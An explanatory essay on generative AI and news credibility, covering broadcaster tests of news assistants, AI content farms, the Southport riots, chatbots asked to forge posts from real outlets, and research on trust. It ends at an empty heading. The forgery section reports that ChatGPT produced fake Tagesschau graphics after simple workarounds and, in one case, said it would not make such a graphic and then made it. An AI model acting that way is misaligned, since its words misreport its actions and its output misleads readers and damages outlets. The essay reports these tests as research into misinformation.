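Naming a trusted outlet doesn't always prevent errors. In June 2025 Radio France asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and told it to use Radio France's reporting where possible. Gemini based its answer on "Charline Explodes the Facts", a comedy segment, and quoted a crude joke about Musk's right arm as though it were evidence. It linked to a video from The Telegraph, a British newspaper, that contained none of this. Gemini also made the comedian's spoken French more formal but kept it in quotation marks. The Radio France journalist who checked the answer objected that it spread false information under the broadcaster's name without mentioning that the source was humorous. The instruction may have made the mistake more likely, because it favoured the publisher without specifying the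 kind of programme.

### How often news assistants get it wrong

The Radio France example comes from one of the largest international tests of how AI assistants handle news. The EBU and the BBC organised it with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages. In late May and early June 2025, each broadcaster put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from audiences and included "Who is the Pope?" and "Is Trump starting a trade war?" Journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and whether the assistant had added its own opinions.

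The assistants' answers had at least one significant problem in 45% of cases, and a problem of some size in 81%. The assistants differed mostly in how often they left out sources or cited sources that didn't support the claim.

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

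Only 20% of the answers had significant problems with accuracy, so the 45% figure does not mean that nearly half were false. The rate of accuracy problems was between 18% and 22% for all four assistants. The raters worked for the broadcasters whose journalism the assistants were using, so they may have been stricter than outsiders. That would affect judgements about context and tone more than judgements about plain errors of fact.

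ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each gave at least one broadcaster an answer naming Francis as the current Pope, weeks after his death. Copilot's answer also included the date he died. The assistants did worst on fast-moving stories. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the number of deaths in the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup. This weakness matters for headlines because they mostly report things that have just changed.

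The assistants refused to answer only 17 times across the full set of 3,113 questions, which included some that broadcasters had added. A BBC journalist complained that Gemini gave explanations instead of writing "we don't know".

In a smaller test the BBC ran in December 2024, 51% of answers had a significant problem, compared with 37% of the BBC's answers in the later round. The drop is too large to be chance alone, given 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second. It is also more impressive than it looks, because the first round used paid versions of three of the assistants and the second used free ones. But the share with significant accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, which could easily be chance. The assistants had become clearly better at citing sources and separating opinion from fact, and perhaps slightly better at getting the facts right.

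The models in that test are now several generations old. No second edition seems to have replaced it, and in July 2026 the EBU was still using the 2025 figures to argue for tighter rules, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The closest successor is Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from a project in which the charity asks leading chatbots the same questions every day. Its staff graded repeated answers to 22 questions on topics such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Many of the answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods related to the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented old policies as current, and several gave one rule for the whole United Kingdom when its four nations had different ones.

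That last mistake again comes from dropping a qualifying phrase, such as "in England". The chatbots of 2026 name the right Pope, but they still make true statements false by shortening them. Full Fact and the EBU used different questions and scales, so their results can't be compared directly to measure progress.

Summaries in search results seem to be less accurate than chatbots, as they were in NPR's test with NewsGuard. The New York Times found in April that about one in ten answers in Google's AI Overviews was wrong, which CJR calculates as hundreds of thousands of errors an hour. Unlike chatbot users, who choose to ask a machine, people who type a question into a search engine get the summary whether they want it or not.

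### Mistakes inside newsrooms

News organisations make such mistakes themselves, and *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) is a running list of them in the trade magazine Press Gazette. In one case, the New York Times printed an AI tool's summary of the views of Pierre Poilievre, Canada's opposition leader, as a direct quotation from him.

In the broadcasters' test, 12% of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation had a significant problem with it. In one, Perplexity quoted Sharon Graham, the leader of the British trade union Unite, as objecting to "drastic pay reductions", when she had said "savage pay cuts". The meaning is close enough for a paraphrase, but readers expect words in quotation marks to be exact. A journalist who copies the sentence into an article has no reason to suspect the error without checking the recording or the original report.

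Some of the other entries on Press Gazette's list have little to do with accuracy. The Australian site Crikey took down a series of articles because a writer had broken its policy by using ChatGPT to edit them. The Sydney Morning Herald removed an academic's article after she admitted using AI to write it. Both outlets were enforcing a rule about authorship, and the articles may have been correct. The list also includes only the cases that somebody caught, so it can't show how often newsrooms publish AI errors, or whether they publish them more often than human ones.

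Newsrooms have the human review that Willison wanted for Apple's summaries, and it should stop an error like "Netanyahu arrested", which any editor following the news would question. Review works less well when the text is plausible. The Mississippi Free Press, a non-profit news site, published an AI-generated column under the name of an author who did not exist. Its editors suspected nothing until an invoice arrived in a different name.

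## Who puts machine-made false news on social media, and why?

Someone sent the Mississippi Free Press a column under the name of an author who did not exist, and later sent an invoice, so the motive was probably the fee. *Fake-Journalisten* (Wannenmacher, 2026) summarises OpenAI's account of an influence operation in Iran that had political motives. With ChatGPT's help, the operators placed almost 100 pieces in real online outlets under the names of seven invented journalists.

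Most producers of machine-made false news seem to want advertising income or political influence, while others want to defraud people or play a joke. A content farm will probably close if its advertisers leave, but a government that pays for propaganda doesn't expect a profit.

### How a content farm earns money

A content farm makes money by selling advertising space. When somebody opens a page, software auctions the space before the page finishes loading. Advertisers often bid to reach a type of reader, whatever site that reader is on, and the site receives part of the winning bid. Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues explain in *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, NewsGuard's running count of such sites, that the advertising companies deliver adverts without regard to a site's quality. Well-known brands therefore pay for false news without meaning to.

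Suppose, using invented figures, that a site earns $2 per thousand page views and pays one cent for each machine-written article. It recovers that cent after five views, but it would need 25,000 views to recover the $50 a freelancer might charge. If the site publishes 100 machine-written articles, of which 99 get 20 views each and one gets 50,000, it earns about $104 and spends $1. With freelancers, it would lose nearly $4,900 on the same traffic. Machine-written articles therefore let the owner profit without knowing in advance which one will succeed.

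Most of those views depend on the headline, because that is what the feed shows. If 100,000 people see a headline and 1% of them click, the site earns $2. A headline that 3% of them click earns $6 and costs no more to write. Feeds also tend to show a post to more people when the first viewers respond to it, which widens the gap in earnings. A false story also has a commercial advantage because no other outlet has it.

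In October 2025 a content farm called News 24 reported that Coca-Cola had threatened to cancel its sponsorship of the Super Bowl if the rapper Bad Bunny performed at half-time. Coca-Cola does not sponsor the Super Bowl. According to NewsGuard (2026), the story carried adverts for Expedia, AT&T, YouTube and several other large companies. NewsGuard had previously found as many as 141 major brands advertising on such sites in a two-month period.

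A site without an editor may also publish falsehoods that its owner never asked for. The German newspaper taz reported in November 2025 that automated news sites had invented a relationship between a journalist and the rapper Kontra K.

Some operators buy established publications, which probably come with readers who already trust them. A new site would take years to earn that trust. GIJN's *The Rise of AI-Generated ‘News’ and Fake Journalists* (2026), published by a network of investigative journalists, recounts an investigation by the news site Futurism into a company run by three Australian brothers. The company had acquired dozens of legitimate news publications and published thousands of articles under more than 50 author names, many with made-up credentials. When Futurism asked for comment, the company deleted dozens of profiles and articles and admitted that the bylines "did not identify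 real people". It then continued publishing under the byline "editorial team" or the names of real people who could not have written so much so quickly.

Social networks also pay popular accounts directly, so a producer may not need a website. During the 2026 football World Cup, European fact-checkers found a wave of AI-generated pictures of sexualised female fans. EU DisinfoLab's *AI Disinfo Hub* reports that the fact-checkers named the platforms' payment schemes as the main cause. A fabricated headline posted as a picture can earn money in the same way.

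### How many content farms there are

NewsGuard's list of AI content farms reached 3,006 sites in 16 languages in March 2026. Its first count, in 2023, found 49 in seven languages. iTnews' *AI powering clickbait news sites* reported that some of the 49 published hundreds of articles a day.

Sadeghi and colleagues list a site only if AI clearly produces a substantial part of its content and there is strong evidence, such as chatbot error messages left in articles, that nobody reviews that content properly. The site must also look as though journalists write it and must not clearly disclose its use of AI.

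The total is hard to compare over time. Regent (2026) reports in *False information spread following Southport stabbings made by AI for profit* that the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, cited 2,089 such sites worldwide in February 2026. That was probably an earlier count from NewsGuard's list, and the March total is 44% higher. But in March NewsGuard also launched a service that finds candidate sites with detection software from Pangram Labs, and its announcement doesn't mention the condition about human review. If NewsGuard has dropped that condition, part of the increase may come from a looser definition.

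NewsGuard reports that the number of sites on its list more than doubled in a year and is growing by 300 to 500 a month. A full year at that pace would have added 3,600 to 6,000 sites, more than the whole list, so most of the acceleration must be recent. New farms may be opening faster, or Pangram's software may be finding old ones that NewsGuard had missed. Both companies sell the detection service and benefit from an alarming total, though NewsGuard's analysts check the software's results. The list doesn't show how many people read these sites.

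### Influence, fraud and pranks

NewsGuard has linked 358 of the 3,006 sites, or 12%, to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation that imitates local newspapers in the United States and Europe. An article on one of these sites gives a false claim a web address that looks like a newspaper's, so that other people can link to it. It can do this without making any money. NewsGuard's *August AI Risk Briefing* (2026) describes another Russian operation, which used AI in a campaign to divide Germany again.

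Commercial and political producers also supply each other with stories. The content farm CitizenWatchReport claimed that two American senators had spent $814,000 on hotels in Ukraine. Russian state media repeated the story, and large social media accounts in the United States then shared it. The claim was useful to Russia whether or not the site's owner cared about Ukraine.

Fraudsters use fake news to attract victims. In a common investment scam, they publish a page that imitates a newspaper's website, with a story that a celebrity has grown rich from a trading scheme and a link to join it. NewsGuard's conditions for including a site on its list don't mention fraud, so the list can't show how common such pages are or how many are machine-written.

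Pranksters' motives are the hardest to classify. An account in Indonesia posts hoax videos about Apple products on TikTok, including an AI-generated one of a magnetic charging port supposedly planned for the iPhone 18. Sadeghi and colleagues write that the account seeks engagement, which could mean amusement, followers or money. Christopher Blair admits to several motives on his Facebook page with the phrase "trollery and propaganda for cash".

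### The Southport case

On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport, in north-west England. Within hours, people online were blaming a Muslim asylum seeker called "Ali Al-Shakati". The name was false. Channel3 Now, a website whose name sounds like a television station's, published it. X then listed the name under "Trending in the UK", and TikTok suggested it to people searching the app.

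The police announced the next day that the name was wrong. They could release little else because the suspect was under 18 and the law limits what they can publish before a trial. Riots began in Southport that evening and spread to other towns over the following days. Crowds attacked mosques and migrants.

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025), the report of a House of Commons inquiry, states that false or unfounded claims about the attacker had received 155 million impressions on X by 9 August, and that users across social media saw the invented name 420,000 times. The report also gives the name a "potential reach" of 1.7 billion people, but that figure adds up the followers of every account or page that used it, whether or not they saw the post. The 155 million and 420,000 figures come from different sources and are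 not strictly comparable, but the general claim that the killer was a Muslim or an asylum seeker seems to have reached far more people than the name did.

The committee concluded that online activity had "played a key part in driving the unrest and violence", and that social media companies' business models reward harmful content. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that certain right-wing figures' accounts drew 38.9 million advert views on X in the week after the Southport murders, with possible revenue of £27,976 a day, or about £5 per thousand views. X, Meta and TikTok all denied profiting. The committee also found that the digital advertising industry had "helped incentivise" the false content, according to Prolific North's *Digital advertising industry “helped incentivise” false and harmful content after Southport attack*. The MPs renewed their calls for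 reform in May 2026, and the government pushed back, according to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety, generative AI and misinformation* (2026).

Ravishaan Muthiah of the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants warned the committee against blaming social media alone, comparing X to a carrier pigeon that nobody would blame for the message it carried. He was right that the hostility already existed. But unlike a pigeon, X promoted the message through its trending list to people who had not asked for it.

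The evidence about AI is weaker than the rest of the story. According to Regent, the Turing Institute found that Channel3 Now had published the false name and that the site was set up to make money. About AI, the institute wrote only that the evidence "suggests" that AI-generated misinformation, with little human oversight, "played a role". Regent's first line states that AI generated part of the false news, and the headline drops "part". He or his editor made the same kind of cut as Apple's software did with the news of Netanyahu's arrest warrant.

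The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee went further than the Turing Institute. Drawing on written evidence from two witnesses, it said that people had used generative AI to spread misleading content and to help certain posts rank higher.

None of this shows that a model invented the name. Channel3 Now could have copied it from a post. Police arrested one X user for spreading false information about the attack but did not have enough evidence to charge them. AI may have helped the commercial site publish the claim quickly, but a person could have typed it in a minute.

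### Counterfeit posts from real outlets

Channel3 Now was an unknown site with an official-sounding name, but forgers can also use the name of a well-known outlet. In late July 2026 a fake post from "Tagesschau", the name of Germany's main television news programme, spread on TikTok, X, Instagram and Facebook. It reported a Russian link to the attack on Berlin's Christopher Street Day parade and was apparently made with ChatGPT. Another fake Tagesschau item, about a threat by Netanyahu, had appeared two weeks earlier.

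CORRECTIV, a German investigative newsroom, then tested how easily chatbots would make such posts. According to Schäfer's *Fake News*, it asked four of the most popular chatbots in Germany for images imitating the Tagesschau and, as spot checks, a few other real outlets. The images were to carry eight false claims, including that Chancellor Friedrich Merz had resigned, that Russia had declared war and that an election had been rigged.

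| Chatbot | What it produced | What limited it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Most of the fakes at once and the rest after simple workarounds; the most convincing images | Would not imitate the New York Times or the BBC |
| Gemini (Google) | Tagesschau, New York Times and BBC fakes | Visible errors in the text of the images |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | Posts in the style of the Tagesschau | A small "AI-Generated" label |
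| Meta AI (Meta) | One fake post | Refused to include the false claim |

ChatGPT made one fake Tagesschau article look like a screenshot, with a desktop and browser window around it, and its reply described the result as more realistic. In another case, its reply stated that it could not make a graphic presenting an unsupported claim as a real news brand's report, but it made the graphic anyway. Separate safeguards probably governed the text and the image, and only the text safeguard worked.

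The results also depended on the outlet. ChatGPT imitated the Tagesschau, the tabloid Bild and CORRECTIV itself, but not the two English-language outlets. OpenAI did not explain the difference, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Gemini built fake news graphics, only Meta AI refused*. Khan and colleagues had similarly found that models writing articles were most cautious in English and about the United States. Jordan News' *Investigation Flags ChatGPT on Fake News* reports that Meta AI cited its copyright and misuse policies when it refused. The copyright policy may be the more useful of the two here, because a chatbot can recognise a logo without knowing whether the news beside it is true.

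CORRECTIV cautioned that other prompts or outlets could give different results, so the test is a poor basis for ranking the companies. But it does show that anybody with a chatbot account could make a convincing fake in August 2026. Later that month, Sommerhalder (2026) reported in *Grosse Sicherheitslücken bei ChatGPT* on a similar investigation with Swiss outlets, in which ChatGPT again had the most serious security gaps.

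Copying an outlet's look works well on a feed because readers see few other signs of the source. On the Tagesschau's website, the browser shows an address that a forger cannot easily copy, but on a feed the only sign of the source may be a logo inside a picture the forger made. The account name appears above the picture, but reposts and screenshots often remove it, as they removed the disclaimers on Blair's jokes. Real outlets also post simple graphics with a photograph, a logo and one line of text, so a forger has few details to get right.

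Readers also rely on a familiar logo instead of judging the claim themselves. Someone who would doubt an unknown site's report that the chancellor had resigned might believe the same report under the Tagesschau logo, because people use trusted sources to avoid checking every claim. The most trusted outlets are therefore the most useful to imitate.

Wannenmacher (2026), in *Fake-Schlagzeilen auf X machen Grok zum Teil der Täuschung*, describes how forgers on X attach fake headlines to real historical cases and use Grok as a second apparent authority. When Grok replies to such a post, it looks as if an independent source had confirmed the false connection.

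### The case of the 28,000 fake items

A gang in China reportedly used language models to produce 28,000 fake news items that drew 2.7 billion views, the largest output attributed to one group. Hu, Sheng and colleagues (2025) report this in one sentence of the introduction to *LLM-Generated Fake News Induces Truth Decay in News Ecosystem*, citing "Zhang, 2024", and do not explain who counted the views or how.

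The average works out to about 96,000 views per item. That is possible if a "view" means an item appeared on somebody's screen as they scrolled, particularly if a few items got most of the views. It's hard to believe if it means somebody opened an article. The case is good evidence that a gang can produce fake news on this scale, but weak evidence of how many people read it.

Hu and colleagues tested whether software that ranks news favours machine-written fakes. They collected true and false celebrity stories, along with the records of 5,000 Twitter users who had shared or commented on them, and had two language models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1, rewrite the stories. Ranking software then ordered the human and machine versions for each user.

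When all the stories were human-written, the software generally ranked real news above fake news. As machine-written stories entered the lists, the users' histories and the software's training data, real news gradually lost that advantage, and some fakes ranked higher. Hu and colleagues link this to how predictable the wording is, and language models are built to produce predictable wording. If commercial feeds work the same way, machine writing gives a content farm both lower costs and a higher ranking. But the experiment used celebrity gossip, and half of the 20 stories in each list were fake, so it can't show how large the effect would be on a real feed.

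### What platforms do about the supply

During the riots of 2024, platforms mostly removed posts one at a time. Meta told the committee that it had taken down 24,000 posts for violence and incitement, 12,000 for hate speech and 2,700 under its rules on hate organisations. Those rules don't cover a post that merely gives a suspect the wrong name. Meta reduced the visibility of misleading posts that fact-checkers had marked. X relied partly on Community Notes, corrections that users write. The Center for Countering Digital Hate looked at 1,060 posts from five prominent accounts and found a note on 0.1% of them, or about one post.

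TikTok removed the false name from its search suggestions on the evening it appeared and from its search results the next day. By then, anyone who had seen the suggestion could have repeated the name elsewhere. TikTok told the committee that it would have liked to act faster.

Google can act earlier, because it chooses which pages may enter Discover. In *Google Brings Search's AI Slop Signals To Discover*, Southern (2026) reported on 4 December 2026 that, according to Google slides, the feed now uses signals from Search aimed at "AI slop", meaning cheap machine-made content published in bulk. An eligibility check also filters out low-quality content and pages that break Google's policies.

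Losing access to Discover should hurt a content farm much more than losing one post, because it cuts off readers for every article. But the owner can start again cheaply under a new name. The slides describe how the filter works but don't give the number of farms that get past it. A filter for poor quality may also miss a well-written false story from a good model, and it has no effect on counterfeit posts on X or TikTok.

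Advertisers can stop funding these sites instead. NewsGuard offers its list through advertising platforms such as The Trade Desk, so a company can exclude AI content farms before its software bids for ad space on them. Each company has to choose to do this, and propaganda sites like those of Storm-1516 can probably manage without the income.

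## Has news lost credibility because of it?

Fake posts, such as one under the Tagesschau's logo announcing the German chancellor's resignation, could damage the credibility of news in several ways, which public debate often fails to distinguish. More people may see false reports, and some may believe them. Others may become so wary that they doubt a true report of a resignation. People may also come to trust the Tagesschau less, or news outlets in general.

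None of these effects guarantees another. People can see many fakes without believing any, and someone who believes a fake and never finds out has no reason to think worse of the news. They may even admire the outlet for breaking the story. It is fairly easy to show that people now see more false items made with AI, but trust is much harder to measure, and some of the most quoted figures are about something else.

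### How many false items people see

AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of what Full Fact checks, according to its report *What's the harm?* (2026). The charity published more than 750 fact checks and related pieces in 2025 (*A system under strain*, 2026), so a quarter would be about 190 a year. Fact-checkers look for claims that are spreading or could do harm, so their workload is a poor guide to how much of the false content online is AI-generated, and it doesn't show what share of all news is both AI-generated and false.

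In *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2025) analyzed 91,452 misleading posts on X that users had flagged through Community Notes. The AI-generated posts tended to be more entertaining than the others and to come from smaller accounts, yet they were more likely to go viral. They were also slightly less believable. Posts can spread because people enjoy them, so a rise in viral fakes doesn't necessarily bring an equal rise in false beliefs.

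Every post in that sample was misleading, so the sample can't show how often ordinary users see such posts. Researchers generally find that users see them less often than people think. *Echoes of Doubt*, a study of whether teaching people about generative AI helps them judge news, notes this and adds that public worry about false information is still relatively high.

### The British study of 112 items

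Full Fact and the University of Westminster tried to estimate the harm in *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, a Full Fact study funded by the UK AI Security Institute. They assessed 112 AI-made or AI-altered items that circulated in Britain between January 2025 and March 2026. People had seen the items tens of millions of times in total.

The assessors used a model by Peter Cunliffe-Jones, a researcher at Westminster. He had compared 250 inaccurate claims to find out how those that led to harm differed from similar ones that didn't. Cunliffe-Jones (2026), in *Fact-checking what matters*, explains that a fact-checker using the model asks three questions in turn:

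1. Would the claim, if believed, give people a substantially false idea of what happened? A report that gets the type of crashed plane wrong would not, but a report that a healthy person has died would.
2. Do enough people believe it to cause a particular harm? One believer was enough for the armed attack on a Washington pizza restaurant that conspiracy theorists had linked to child abuse, whereas a damaging consumer boycott needs thousands.
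3. Do the believers have the means and the motive to act on it, now or after hearing it again?

The results divide the 112 items into three groups.

| Assessment | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only narrowly inaccurate | 18 | 16.1% |
| Substantially misleading, with little or no potential for specific harm | 48 | 42.9% |
| Substantially misleading, with potential for specific harm | 46 | 41.1% |

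Full Fact adds the lower two rows together to get its headline figure of 83.9% of items that were substantially misleading. The upper two rows add up to the 58.9% of items with little or no potential for specific harm. So even among the misleading items, only about half could plausibly lead to something like a scam, a health scare or a riot.

The 83.9% figure is based on assessors' judgments of the items, not on asking the public. Full Fact writes that these items "added to reasons for the public to distrust information", but this conclusion follows automatically once an assessor marks an item as misleading, because the model counts every substantially false claim as adding to distrust "at a tiny incremental level". That assumption is reasonable for people who discover that they were fooled, but doubtful for those who never do.

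The 41.1% figure has a better basis, since assessors had to consider who believed each item and what they could do about it, but it is still a forecast. Cunliffe-Jones himself wants independent researchers to compare the model's predictions with what actually happens, and thinks it will be difficult to get different fact-checkers to apply it consistently. The broadest predictions will be the hardest to test, because any change they describe would have many other causes. The assessors identified 39 possible outcomes that could affect a large part of society or all of it, for example by changing political attitudes.

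Full Fact also describes the 112 items as a snapshot. Fact-checkers selected them, so the percentages don't apply to AI content in general. The items were videos, faked audio, altered pictures and false statements from chatbots. Written headlines might be more or less harmful.

### What people tell pollsters

At the end of March 2026, YouGov polled a representative sample of British adults for Full Fact. The most repeated result is that 48% of people have lost trust in institutions because of misinformation. Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026) described this group as "nearly half the public".

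YouGov found that 80% of adults were concerned about political misinformation, and 48% of those concerned, or about 38% of all adults, said it had affected their trust in political institutions over the past year. The question was about bodies such as parliament, so it doesn't measure whether people trust newspapers or broadcasters less. It also covered political misinformation from every source, including politicians' misleading speeches as well as fake headlines from chatbots.

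People may not know why their trust has changed. Someone who dislikes the government for other reasons can easily agree that misinformation played a part. The poll is better evidence of how unsure people feel than of why their trust changed. Only 3% were very confident that they could tell genuine political information from fakes online, and 8% trusted social media platforms to provide accurate information. AI tools were trusted by 20%, more than twice the share for political parties.

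The longest comparable international series on trust in news comes from the Reuters Institute's Digital News Report, which is based on an annual survey of whether people trust most news most of the time. The average share who said they did, across the markets surveyed, was 44% in 2021, 42% in 2022, and 40% in each year from 2023 to 2025. The institute surveys people at the start of each year, so ChatGPT had been public for about two months when the average first reached 40%. Trust then held steady for two years, while NewsGuard's list of AI content farms grew from 49 sites to more than a thousand.

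If machine-made news were destroying trust quickly, trust should have fallen during those two years. A slower effect is still possible. Trust was unusually high in 2021 because many people turned to established outlets during the pandemic, and it might have recovered after 2023 if false content hadn't been spreading. An average can also stay steady while trust falls in one country and rises in another.

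### The argument that fears are overblown

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, who study communication and psychology, argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that people overestimate how much generative AI will affect the supply, quality and targeting of false content.

The main argument is that demand limits how much misinformation people consume. False stories were already plentiful, free and cheap to make, yet the average internet user read very few of them. Most were read by a small group of very active people who are distinguished by strong partisanship or low trust in institutions, and who can already find as many false stories as they want. Everyone else has limited attention and spends most of it on a handful of mainstream outlets, so another million fake articles will mostly go unread.

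A link between reading false news and distrusting real news may not mean that false news causes distrust. If distrustful people seek out false stories, the two will appear together even if the stories have no effect on anyone.

Simon and colleagues pointed out that AI can also improve the quality of reliable journalism, which most people see far more of than false news. Suppose someone reads 100 reliable stories for every false one. If AI made reliable stories 5% more appealing, that person might read five more of them. To add five false stories, AI would have to make false stories 500% more appealing, an improvement 100 times as large. For someone who reads 20 reliable stories for every false one, the improvement would have to be 20 times as large. They gave this range of 20 to 100 times, and knew of no reason to expect AI to improve false stories so much more than reliable ones.

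The sum's weakness is that it gives every story equal weight. The false claims about the Southport attacker did harm that no number of accurate stories on other subjects could offset. Simon and colleagues also limited their argument to deliberate misinformation. They set aside models' accidental false statements because they saw no clear way for a well-meaning user's mistake to spread and become a significant risk. About a year later, Apple's software was sending false headlines to people's phones under the BBC's name. Those people had chosen a mainstream outlet and didn't want false news, so low demand for it couldn't protect them.

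They also acknowledged that most of their evidence came from rich democracies with strong news media, and that the effects could be worse elsewhere.

Simon and Altay returned to the subject in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), after a year in which nearly half the world's population had the chance to vote. They concluded that the predicted effects of AI on the 2024 elections had not appeared, and that politicians' willingness to lie had mattered much more. Their main explanation was that people are hard to persuade. One analysis of 40 field experiments, for instance, estimated that campaign contact and advertising have an average effect of zero on how Americans vote in general elections.

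But a voter can stay loyal to a party and still lose faith in headlines, so an unchanged election result is weak evidence about trust in news. The same essay cites more relevant evidence from Altay and a colleague, Jan Pfänder, who combined studies of more than 194,000 people in 40 countries. They found that, on average, people are good at spotting false news but too sceptical of true news. Readers at Penn State made the same mistake, rejecting about 40% of the real stories they saw. If this is the typical mistake, a rise in fakes is more likely to harm news by making people doubt true stories than by making them believe false ones.

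### Does repetition wear people down?

Critics of this reassuring view can reply that most studies test a single exposure, while people on social media may see the same false claim repeatedly. Psychologists have shown many times that people find a statement more believable if they have seen it before, an effect called illusory truth. Lisa Fazio and her colleagues (2022) also found it outside the laboratory when they texted people trivia statements over about two weeks and later asked how true each one seemed.

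Simon and Altay accept the effect but doubt that it carries over well to politics. When Republicans repeatedly saw false statements by Donald Trump, they believed them more, but Democrats believed them less. The effect also disappeared in experiments when people didn't trust the source or thought the information around them was of low quality. Simon and Altay also cite a campaign that showed 1.7 million American voters an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months, with minimal results.

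The advertising study is the weakest evidence here, since it measured voting, and people know that adverts are trying to persuade them. Trivia statements are just as far from news. The findings about sources are stronger, but less reassuring than they seem. If repetition stops persuading people once they think their feed is full of rubbish, they are protected by suspicion, which probably makes them doubt true stories in that feed too. A fake post under the Tagesschau's logo also appears to come from a trusted source.

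### Real reports dismissed as fake

Once people know that convincing fakes exist, someone caught doing wrong, such as a politician, can dismiss a genuine recording or report as fake. The American law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the "liar's dividend" in 2019.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines an item's credibility as the chance that it is genuine, given what the reader knows, and the liar's dividend as 1 minus that chance. Suppose readers think 2% of damaging reports about politicians are fabricated and have no other way to judge a particular report. To them, a denial has a 2% chance of being honest. If they come to think 30% are fabricated, that chance rises to 30%, and a guilty politician benefits as much as an innocent one.

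The liar's dividend depends on how common readers believe fakes to be, so warnings about AI could increase it even if the number of fakes stayed the same. Simon and colleagues similarly worried that excessive alarm could reduce trust in accurate news. They also observed that the tactic of calling real evidence fake doesn't depend on AI. In 2017, long before anyone could generate such a recording on request, Trump questioned whether the "Access Hollywood" tape was authentic.

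Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians benefit from calling true stories fake in *The Liar's Dividend*, a series of five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a scandal involving a politician, and some then read a response in which the politician called the story fake. This false denial raised support for the politician and worked better than apologising or staying silent. It was effective against written reports but did little against video.

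A headline is as easy to deny as any other written report, and on a feed it often has no article or footage beside it. In the experiments, participants who read the denials did not become less trusting of the media in general, so the damage seems to be limited to the story in question. However, each participant saw only one denial from one politician, and a public that heard such denials every week might react differently. Video may also lose some of its advantage over text as people learn how easily AI can fake it.

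### Does trust fall after exposure?

Few researchers have followed real news readers and measured their trust afterwards. Ognyanova, Lazer, Robertson and Wilson did so around the 2018 American midterm elections, in *Misinformation in action* (2020). They surveyed people before and after the vote and tracked which websites a few hundred of them visited. Those who had visited fake news sites trusted the mainstream media less in the second survey than similar people who had not.

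*Echoes of Doubt* cites this work for the concern that false information may harm trust in democratic institutions. But among moderates and conservatives, confidence in political institutions rose with exposure to fake news, at a time when Republicans were in power. This pattern makes sense because fake news sites often attack the press and praise one party. People, not machines, wrote the false stories in 2018. Readers were also not randomly assigned to the sites, so the decline in trust in the press could have had another cause, such as a growing dislike of the press that led people to those sites.

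A field experiment at the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German newspaper, avoids the problem of self-selection. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, had 17,199 of its readers take one of two quizzes in early 2025. One group had to identify which pictures in three pairs were AI-generated. The other group saw only real pictures and had to name the countries where they were taken. The first quiz was much harder because it was meant to show readers how poorly they could recognise fakes. Only 28% of answers to it were correct, against 88% for the second quiz.

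| Outcome | Effect of the AI quiz |
|---|---|
| Concern about disinformation | Up by 0.31 standard deviations |
| Trust in each outlet or platform | Down by about 0.05 standard deviations |
| Visits to the newspaper's pages in the next three days | Up by 2.5% |
| Subscribers still paying after five months | Up by about 1.1 percentage points |

Readers trusted every source slightly less, including the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, public television, the tabloid *Bild*, X and TikTok. Campante and colleagues also report that trust fell by about 0.1 standard deviations on a combined measure of all of them. The *Süddeutsche Zeitung*'s own rating fell by about 0.02 points on a scale from 0 to 3, equivalent to one reader in 50 rating it a point lower.

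The same readers then used the newspaper more. About a third fewer of them cancelled their subscriptions, which the researchers valued at €456,000 a year for the publisher. The researchers suggest that when people find news harder to judge, they need a reliable outlet more, even if they trust it a little less than before, because they think the alternatives have become even worse. If so, an outlet can lose trust in surveys without losing its audience.

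The gain probably doesn't extend to every publisher. About 94% of the participants already subscribed to the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, and the extra visits came mainly from heavy readers, while light readers visited no more than before. The increase also came from readers who went directly to the newspaper rather than through social media. A local news site that depends on strangers noticing its headlines in a feed might lose trust and not gain any loyal readers. One of the four researchers works for the newspaper, which has an interest in the result. However, its records of visits and cancellations are harder to bias than survey answers.

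Learning that they couldn't reliably tell real pictures from generated ones made readers in the experiment trust a good newspaper slightly less, even though none of them had read a fabricated headline. This fits the idea behind the liar's dividend, that awareness of fakes can reduce trust in genuine reporting. The effect may also apply to readers who hear about fakes mainly from news coverage.

The effect on concern may not last. In a survey of 1,683 people in February 2026, Campante and colleagues found no difference in concern between the groups (−0.017 standard deviations). The survey was large enough that it would almost certainly have detected an effect of the original size. But one quiz is a mild intervention and can't show what happens to people who discover every few weeks that a headline has fooled them.

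## Can software recognise a machine-written headline?

Readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* could rarely identify a generated picture, and people do little better with generated text, so many people hope that software will do it for them. Most such software tries to establish who wrote a text, not whether the text is true.

There are three main approaches. Detectors look for traces that a language model leaves in its wording by accident. Watermarks are traces that the company running the model adds on purpose. Provenance data is a signed record of who made a file and how. Each is difficult to use on a headline of only a dozen words.

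### Detectors that look for accidental traces

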